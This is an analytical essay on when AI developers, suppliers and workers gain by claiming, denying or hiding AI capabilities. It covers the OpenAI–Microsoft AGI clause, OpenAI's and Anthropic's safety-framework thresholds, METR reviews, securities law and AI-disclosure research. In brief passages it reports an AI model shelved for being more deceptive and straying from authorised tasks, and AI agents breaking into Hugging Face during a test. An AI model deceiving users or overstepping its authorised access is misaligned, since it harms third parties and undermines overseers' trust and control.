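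As Musk predicted, the board did not declare AGI while the clause was in force. But in 2025 OpenAI's executives reportedly thought they were close to being able to declare it, and Microsoft feared that they would do so too early. If OpenAI had simply been protecting Microsoft, as Musk believed, Microsoft would have had little reason to fear this.

Musk also wrote his complaint before the public knew about the $100 billion test. If that test governed Microsoft's rights to GPT-4, the model's exam results were irrelevant. Musk would have had to show that GPT-4 could generate about $100 billion in profit, which would have been much harder than showing that it did well on exams.

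Musk refiled the case in August 2024. He now asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence invalid. If the court found the licence valid, he asked it to rule instead that GPT-4, two newer versions of it and OpenAI's next models were AGI.

The case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in 2026. By then, judging by AP's account, it was mainly about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims.

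The court therefore never decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. By then, a ruling would have had little practical effect on Microsoft's access, because since the previous October its licence had covered models built after AGI.

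## When do developers gain by claiming or denying advanced capabilities?

The Microsoft contract gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Developers face similar choices even without such a contract, because what they say about a model influences investors, customers, recruits and regulators. Claiming AGI currently brings few obligations, but admitting that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks may delay a product.

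### A simple model of the choice

A developer that has just tested a new model can claim that the model has some advanced ability, deny it, or stay silent. A claim may bring in capital, staff, customers and prestige. It may also lead to required safeguards, a later release, regulation and legal liability. A denial avoids those burdens but gives up the publicity. A false claim or denial also risks the developer's credibility.

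Compared with telling the truth, the expected gain from a false statement is

$$V = B - qL$$

where $B$ is the benefit it brings, $q$ is the chance that outsiders can show it is false, and $L$ is what the developer loses if they do. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a false claim brings in $50 million of investment, a false denial saves $40 million in safeguards and delays, and exposure costs $100 million in both cases. Outsiders can expose 80% of false statements if the criterion is clear, but only 10% if it is unclear.

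| | Clear criterion | Unclear criterion |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 50 − 80 = −$30 million | 50 − 10 = +$40 million |
| False denial | 40 − 80 = −$40 million | 40 − 10 = +$30 million |

Developers can profit from falsely claiming or denying that they have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the criterion for it is unclear, but they lose money by doing so when it is clear. A company that uses the term "AGI" without defining it can always tell critics that it meant something else.

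The table leaves out how listeners react. Investors who know that nobody can check such claims will give them less weight. If the benefit of a false claim fell from $50 million to $5 million, making the claim would lose money even under the unclear criterion. Honest developers would suffer too, because investors would also discount true claims.

Saying nothing is often better for the developer than a false denial, because it may save the same $40 million without giving anyone a statement to disprove. So a false denial makes sense mainly when a policy, a regulator or a reporter forces the developer to answer.

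Developers' interests can influence their claims even when nobody lies, because people who would benefit from one interpretation of ambiguous test results may sincerely come to believe it. A company that fools itself could publish the same statement as one that deceives the public, so motives are hard to establish from outside.

### A promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival that nears AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise goes against the company's commercial interests, but OpenAI justifies it by the danger of a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise, together with the cap on investors' returns, as a way to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

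It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, after the company published new principles that gave AGI less emphasis. But the charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise in June 2026. Altman had also written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology so that no one has the ring. Someone who believes this has a reason not to put OpenAI's resources behind a single rival, even a careful one. While the charter remains unchanged, OpenAI can cite either it or the new principles.

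Even if the promise stands, OpenAI decides when it applies. It would have to conclude that a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously, and is closer to AGI than OpenAI is. The charter's two-year trigger also requires a forecast about another company's private research. OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that none of these conditions is met, and the charter gives outsiders no part in the decision.

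In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI "before we do". Anthropic might seem to qualify, since its Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on one overall index in September. OpenAI could reply that neither company is close to AGI, or that OpenAI got there first. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no other project can come close before it does, so the promise can never take effect.

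### OpenAI rates Astra "Critical"

Most safety frameworks also let the developer decide whether a model has reached a given capability threshold. The company writes the thresholds, tests its models, interprets the results and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

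OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it also built a complete attack on a well-protected browser. The attack ran commands on the victim's computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

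Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned customers that the new safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI could probably have avoided the rating. The definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and the published expert assessments describe one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that two systems are not many and kept Astra at the lower "High" level, where it had placed GPT-5.6 Sol. Its choice of the higher rating is good evidence that commercial interests do not always prevent a developer from recognising a dangerous ability.

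The admission also had benefits, since a company that calls its model the first to reach a critical level is telling customers that the model is extraordinarily powerful. Some of the delay had a different cause, a two-week pause in certain training after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but the break-in made outsiders more likely to scrutinise a claim that OpenAI's next model posed no special danger.

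The rating also didn't delay the release for long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's launch on 3 September, two days after the company confirmed the rating and 27 days after it first said it could not rule it out. OpenAI had decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other layers of protection, so this doesn't mean that 8.5% of real attacks would succeed. But "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold and is at least as open to interpretation as "many", so a developer that honestly recognises an ability can still overrate its own safeguards.

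### A model that OpenAI did not release

Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

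OpenAI's decision to hold back the model was about how the model behaved, so it is weak evidence of whether the company recognises new abilities honestly. It does show that OpenAI will act on an internal test result even when that means losing a product. OpenAI gave up less than it would have a month earlier, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. A model that ignored its instructions could also have driven away customers and exposed the company to lawsuits. OpenAI had both safety and self-interested reasons to hold it back, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

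### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's equivalent framework sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company worries about this ability because a developer whose models help build better ones could reach all the other dangerous abilities very quickly.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, a company's AI can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect and double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused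 much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

"Double" here means two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold improvement per year, together they bring a ninefold improvement, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold one. Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because experiments still need computers and many ideas fail.

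Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer, Sam McCandlish, co-founded the company and presumably owns shares in it. The board and a trust that helps govern Anthropic see the decision afterwards, and they must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway.

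Anthropic's earlier safety policy required it to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026, so crossing the threshold now matters less. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, an Anthropic employee says the company had always been free to revise its commitments and had specifically warned that it might.

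Critics suspect a financial motive. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the policy changes coincided with a rise in Anthropic's valuation and its filing to go public. The timing fits that theory, but Anthropic was raising money for most of its existence, so almost any change would have happened near a fundraising round. Anthropic openly gave concern about competitors as a reason, whereas critics infer the wish to please investors. The two motives are hard to separate because a company that falls behind its rivals is also worth less.

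On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. It then weakened the consequences of crossing thresholds just as it was becoming less able to say that it hadn't crossed this one. But we know this only because Anthropic published it. The company had also committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage by its most capable new models, so that it would not have to rely solely on its own judgement about the threshold.

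Crossing the research threshold still has some consequences. If a model crosses it and Anthropic removes important information from its public risk report, an outside organisation must review the full version. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It need not delay if it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

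This second promise gives Anthropic the opposite incentive to the one OpenAI's charter creates. OpenAI can keep competing if it judges that its rivals are far from AGI, while Anthropic can keep going if it judges that they are close. Each company makes its own judgement about research that its rivals keep secret.

Weaker consequences for crossing a capability threshold also reduce the temptation to deny crossing it. A company that must halt development when it crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. The 2026 policy gives Anthropic less reason to hide a crossing, but it also gives the public less protection when Anthropic admits to one.

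### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can finish, has repeatedly checked Anthropic's reasoning about this threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and decided that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because evidence from after its release suggested the model could not automate research. The miscount favoured Anthropic, but a single mistake like that could easily be carelessness.

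The August report raised a more serious problem. It disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR found that the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible".

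In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

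Of the cases here, this one best supports the view that developers' interests bias their recognition of advanced capabilities. Anthropic described the same evidence twice, and the public description left out the doubt in the private one and put the company on the more convenient side of its own threshold. This is still only moderate evidence of bias, because the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate and Anthropic gave the private description to an evaluator that was able to criticise the difference and did so.

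Other parts of the report were unflattering. One disclosure became The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had also given a Claude model access to internal messages and documents and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review began by acknowledging its conflict of interest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for alarming information that Anthropic did not have to publish, provided the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

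The changing definition makes the August sentence harder to judge. On 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR assessed, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The clarification did not exempt Anthropic from the threshold, despite timing that could look suspicious, because METR found that progress was speeding up.

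### What METR could see, and what readers could not

METR had much more direct access to evidence for its next assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

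Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
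| The same, with other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration but stressed how uncertain this estimate was.

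The public can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, McCandlish conceded in a post that the redactions would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify, but argued that they protected commercially sensitive details.

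Anthropic has admitted to a commercial motive for the secrecy. There is also a safety reason, since instructions for faster AI development could intensify the race that Anthropic says it fears. Outsiders cannot establish whether the company also removed material because it was embarrassing. If it did, the redactions do not seem to have hidden reassuring evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence strengthens the case for acceleration. He also notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

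Anthropic had even more control over publication under an earlier arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that the company could have vetoed their entire review. It removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But a veto right weakens even published reviews, because readers cannot know whether the company blocked others. Under the later terms, METR could at least reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence METR's findings depended on.

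### When a big number is good publicity

Anthropic has also published figures that make AI's effect on its work look large. *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Elsewhere, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model. If it claims a fourfold gain to customers but less than a twofold gain in a safety report, it might seem to be choosing the number that suits each audience.

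However, the numbers measure different things. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for discovering better algorithms. Labour must then become four times as productive to double the rate of discovery. If algorithms and computing power each account for half of all progress, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, doubling the rate of discovery makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take a ninefold gain in labour productivity. A company could therefore truthfully report both a fourfold gain in productivity and less than a doubling of the overall rate of progress.

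Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold figure to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but each worked four times as fast, and calls this very unlikely. Anthropic itself described the eightfold increase in code as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, which a company that was simply exaggerating would not have volunteered.

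### A threshold met before a share sale

In early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reports that Anthropic stated in its registration document (S-1) that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its findings on 5 November, and AP (2026) reported them the same day. The next day, Cotra argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

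On 10 November Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Nine days later it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

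Anthropic's policy allows it to use expectations, and it had a respectable reason to do so, because METR's range extended well below two and a careful person could doubt that anyone had yet observed a doubling. A less flattering explanation is that if Anthropic had announced an observed doubling, people would have asked when it began and whether the company had been wrong in August. No public document shows that this concern influenced the wording.

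It's unclear which answer would have helped the share sale. Some investors would welcome news that Anthropic's research was speeding itself up, while others would worry about new laws, lawsuits or a forced pause. The company had also already made its general concern public. Brinsa reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies in September to slow down, warning that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors.

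### How securities law treats vague and specific claims

US securities law gives companies an incentive to be vague when they boast. Courts generally dismiss investors' lawsuits over vague boasts like "our technology is revolutionary", which lawyers call puffery, because a reasonable investor would not rely on them. A false statement about a specific fact that matters to investors is much riskier. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in an AI-driven investment process.

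"AGI has arrived" is closer to the puffery. An investor who sued Nvidia over Huang's post would first have to establish what "AGI" meant, and then prove that it had not arrived. It would be far easier to prove that a score on a named benchmark was false. In the model above, an undefined term lowers both the chance that anyone can show a statement is false and the penalty if they do.

The rules are stricter for a company's first public share sale. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over an important falsehood or misleading omission in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings, but it excludes first public share sales. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document isn't false merely because it proves wrong,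 but that the opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis.

If a company's registration document said its research was not yet twice as fast, while its executives privately thought it plausibly was, investors might argue that the omitted doubt misled them. Anthropic's August report was not an offering document, but this hypothetical case shows why the company's lawyers would probably have wanted a fuller statement in November.

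For the same reason, an admission in an S-1 is weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary one. Warnings protect the company from later lawsuits, so lawyers tend to include many. The rules may also encourage companies to describe expectations, which are easier to defend than observations. That could have shaped Anthropic's wording, although its policy had used "observe or expect" since at least July.

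### Suppliers and investors

Chip suppliers have even less reason for caution than developers. If Huang declares that AGI has arrived, Nvidia doesn't have to add safeguards to a model or delay its release, and customers who believe him may buy more chips. Nvidia also invested in OpenAI that February, so it gains if OpenAI's value rises. The simple model therefore predicts that suppliers will claim AGI more freely than developers. In September, Huang did make a flat announcement, while Brockman gave a personal opinion and left the verdict to users. But this is a sample of only two people, and Huang may simply speak more boldly.

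These interests are documented, but we can only infer their effect on what Huang said. We would learn more from statements that went against his interests, such as his concession in March that 100,000 AI agents had no chance of building Nvidia.

People who already hold shares in an AI company benefit when others believe its models are close to AGI, while investors still negotiating a purchase price benefit from doubt. Employees with shares also gain from that belief, which is a reason for caution about using staff surveys as evidence of what AI can do, even when the answers are honest.

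Since April 2026, Microsoft no longer stands to lose revenue if OpenAI declares AGI. It still has its stake in OpenAI, so it now mostly gains from optimism about OpenAI's technology. This change offers a rough test of whether financial interests affect what people call AGI. If Nadella became much more willing to call OpenAI's systems AGI after April, and people with no stake in the company did not, the risk of losing revenue had probably affected what he said before.

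## Why might users and institutions misjudge or hide what AI can do?

Most people judge AI by their own use of chatbots, the work their colleagues hand in, and what employers and experts tell them. They may overlook an ability a system has, notice it but keep quiet, or credit the system with an ability it lacks.

When people hide what AI can do, they can cause others to misjudge it. Suppose an employee has a chatbot write a market report and hands it in as her own work. Her manager then overestimates her ability and underestimates the chatbot's.

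### The cost of admitting to AI

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested whether people who hide their use of AI have good reason to. They ran four online studies, according to Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025). In one, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to mention the tool. Their fear was realistic, because when 1,215 people rated descriptions of employees, they thought less of those who had help from AI than of those who had other help or none.

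The researchers then had 1,718 people act as hiring managers and choose between candidates who used AI daily or never. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. In the last study, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. Reif cautions that all the evaluators were judging strangers, and that a colleague's reputation for hard work might weaken the effect.

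Admitting to using AI also reduces trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. According to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Explaining that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it did not help. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

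An employee who uses AI therefore has to weigh a certain loss of trust from admitting it against a larger loss that may never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting it lowers trust by 20 points and being found out lowers it by 30. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of being found out is above two-thirds. Most workplaces do not require disclosure anyway, according to Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026).

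To find out why trust falls, Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and reading a letter that dismissed a colleague. One group saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who hadn't been told about ChatGPT would trust the director more than a random person who had about 63% of the time. The ChatGPT group also considered the director less committed and less authentic, and his working practices less typical.

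That sample is small, and a dismissal letter is probably among the worst places to admit to using AI. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found that people objected much less to using AI for practical tasks, such as writing code or organising schedules, than for social ones. An accountant who admits to using AI on a spreadsheet might lose far less trust than the managing director did.

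### When workers avoid the tool

Most of these experiments used imaginary employees. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) instead hired 450 real freelancers on the job site Upwork to sort images into categories. The workers chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would review their results and help decide who got more work at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

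Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was private but in only 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They gave up correct answers, and possibly a better-paid job, to avoid looking dependent on AI. They did this even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same AI-assisted task. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the site made no difference.

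Almog later had returning workers rate one another and paid them based on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. They still penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The freelancers were therefore right to expect a penalty, at least from people like themselves. An employer who judged the AI tool by how workers performed while being observed would have underestimated how much it could help.

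### How many people hide it?

Surveys differ widely on how many workers hide their use of AI. In a survey of 48,340 people by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own, according to Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI*. EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports that the software company Ivanti put the share who kept their use secret from employers at 32% in 2025. In September 2026, Euronews reported that 39% of workers had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it, 30% had accepted praise for work AI had largely produced, and 19% said such work had contributed to a promotion.

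Some of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions. Not mentioning a tool is less serious than claiming its work as your own, and many people would admit only to not mentioning it. People who hide their AI use from their boss may also hide it from a pollster. Almog cites research by Ling, Kale and Imas, who found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey with little at stake.

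Workers may be hiding their use of AI less often. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 2,037 working Americans for WalkMe, which sells software to help employees use AI tools. The share who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026.

Workers also hide their AI use for reasons other than embarrassment. Among those in Ivanti's survey who hid it, 36% liked having a "secret advantage" and 27% didn't want people to question their abilities. Some fear for their jobs. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, told Lichtenberg that once employees have taught an AI system what they know, a manager could shrink a team from ten people to three. *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI* (Caldwell, 2026) cites a ResumeBuilder survey in which 62.8% of workers anxious about layoffs had never told their manager that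 AI was doing the work. At companies that had already laid people off, the figure was 74.3%. This fits the idea that fear causes secrecy, but such companies may differ in other ways, such as by giving each remaining worker more to do.

Some workers instead hide that they avoid AI. In a survey of 918 employed adults by Omni Calculator (2026), 26% had avoided or refused to use AI without telling their manager or team, most often out of pride in their own work. In WalkMe's survey, 28.3% said they had pretended to know about AI in a meeting. Managers may therefore overestimate how much some employees use AI and underestimate how much others do, and it is unclear which error is larger overall.

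### Rating the same work lower

Other experiments keep the work the same and change only what people believe about its source. In one from *Me vs. the machine?*, everyone read the same advice, written by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some participants that another online worker had written it. Those who knew the real source rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it. The label caused this difference. This is good evidence that people undervalue what AI can do, since knowing that a machine wrote advice does not normally make it less effective.

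Many similar experiments are weaker evidence of this because participants rate the person who used AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers of identical code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had used AI. This may have been reasonable, because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if AI could have written much of it. The penalty can even come from a high opinion of AI, since someone who considers it a brilliant programmer has more reason to give the engineer less credit. The larger penalty that women and older workers received for the same code is harder to justify.

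Moral disapproval also affects the ratings. In an experiment by the software company Atlassian, 961 American office workers judged identical pieces of writing. They considered the writer lazier and "less principled" when they knew that AI had helped, according to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. People could judge the writer's character this way even if they believed that the AI had written superbly.

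Readers of creative writing may care who wrote it. *The authenticity penalty* (2026) summarises 16 experiments, with more than 27,000 participants, in which readers valued creative writing less when they believed AI had been involved. A reader may want a poem about grief to come from a person who has grieved. If they give a poem a low rating for that reason, the rating is weak evidence of how well AI can write poems.

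The penalty can still have practical consequences. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* describes a study in which 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. Patients who avoid such doctors would miss out on better care if AI improves the doctors' diagnoses, which the study did not test.

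### The AI effect

People also undervalue AI when they stop thinking a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit called the "AI effect." Musser says the field redrew the boundary between human and machine after programs mastered chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. He thinks the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the boundary instead.

This history doesn't show that the people who moved the boundary were wrong. Some had learned from the machines. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess at a champion's level without broad intelligence, so it would have been a mistake to keep treating chess skill as proof of it.

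The AI effect is an error when people lower their opinion of a task *only because* a machine has done it. Suppose someone says that a good legal argument requires real understanding, then calls one insightful without knowing that AI wrote it. If she finds out and dismisses it as clever word-matching, she has done so without learning anything new about the argument itself. She would have a good reason to change her mind if she found, for example, that the model had copied the argument from a textbook.

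### Crediting AI with too much

Modern chatbots give people far better reasons to feel understood than Eliza did in the 1960s. Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, write that witty and even sarcastic replies lead people to assume that AI is conscious. They recorded the brain activity of 40 people who received feedback supposedly from another person, a more conscious AI or a less conscious AI. Such an experiment can show how people react to an AI they believe is conscious, but not how many chatbot users believe this.

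Believing that a chatbot has a mind is different from overestimating its abilities. A user might think that a chatbot has feelings but is bad at arithmetic, or that it has no inner life but is always right. The second belief is more dangerous in an office. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* distinguishes using AI to support your own reasoning, as you might use a calculator, from "cognitive surrender", which means replacing your own judgement with the AI's. According to the headline, people who trust AI highly are more prone to this.

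People can also overestimate how much AI helps them. In WalkMe's survey, 90% of workers felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. Half said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than doing it by hand would have taken. They presumably expected the AI to manage it, or they would have given up sooner. In a clearer case, a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 19%, but the developers believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. The models of late 2026 are much better at programming, so the slowdown may well be gone. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason not to rely on what users report.

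### What does the public believe?

Americans disagree about whether AI already thinks better than people do. In July 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens how AI's ability to think compared with the average person's. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that 33% said AI was better, 25% said the two were about the same, and 29% said AI was worse, so 58% thought AI at least matched the average person. Respondents rated AI higher on factual questions (44% said it was better than humans and 18% said worse) than on creative ones (25% better and 37% worse).

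YouGov did not ask about AGI, so its poll does not show that 58% of Americans think AGI exists. Someone can believe that AI thinks as well as an average person without believing that it could do an average person's job. The poll also took place before OpenAI released Astra.

The answers depended on respondents' opinions of people as well as of AI. Respondents considered AI better than the average person by a margin of 4 points, but better than Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, even though nearly all Americans who follow politics would place themselves near one of those groups. 52% said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51% said the same of Joe Biden. Some of these respondents were presumably expressing dislike of the politician rather than assessing a language model.

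The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey came closer to asking experts whether AGI exists. The experts' median forecast for when the panel would agree that it does was 2050, so they evidently didn't expect most of their colleagues to say yes soon, at least under the institute's strict definition.

### Institutions with something to protect

Professionals have a reason to play down AI, because their incomes depend on work that AI might do. There is good evidence that they use AI too little. Almog cites studies of recruiters, radiologists and judges who made less accurate decisions because they overrode useful recommendations. But the usual explanation is that they were overconfident in their own judgement, which would lead to the same behaviour even if their jobs were safe.

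Almog also cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges changed how they used algorithmic advice when they faced more public scrutiny. This suggests that reputation matters, but the scrutiny came near elections, so the judges' career incentives changed at the same time. None of these studies shows a profession denying what AI can do to protect its members. Doctors and lawyers see failures that benchmark designers miss, and may be liable for them, so their caution can be sincere and correct even when it is profitable.

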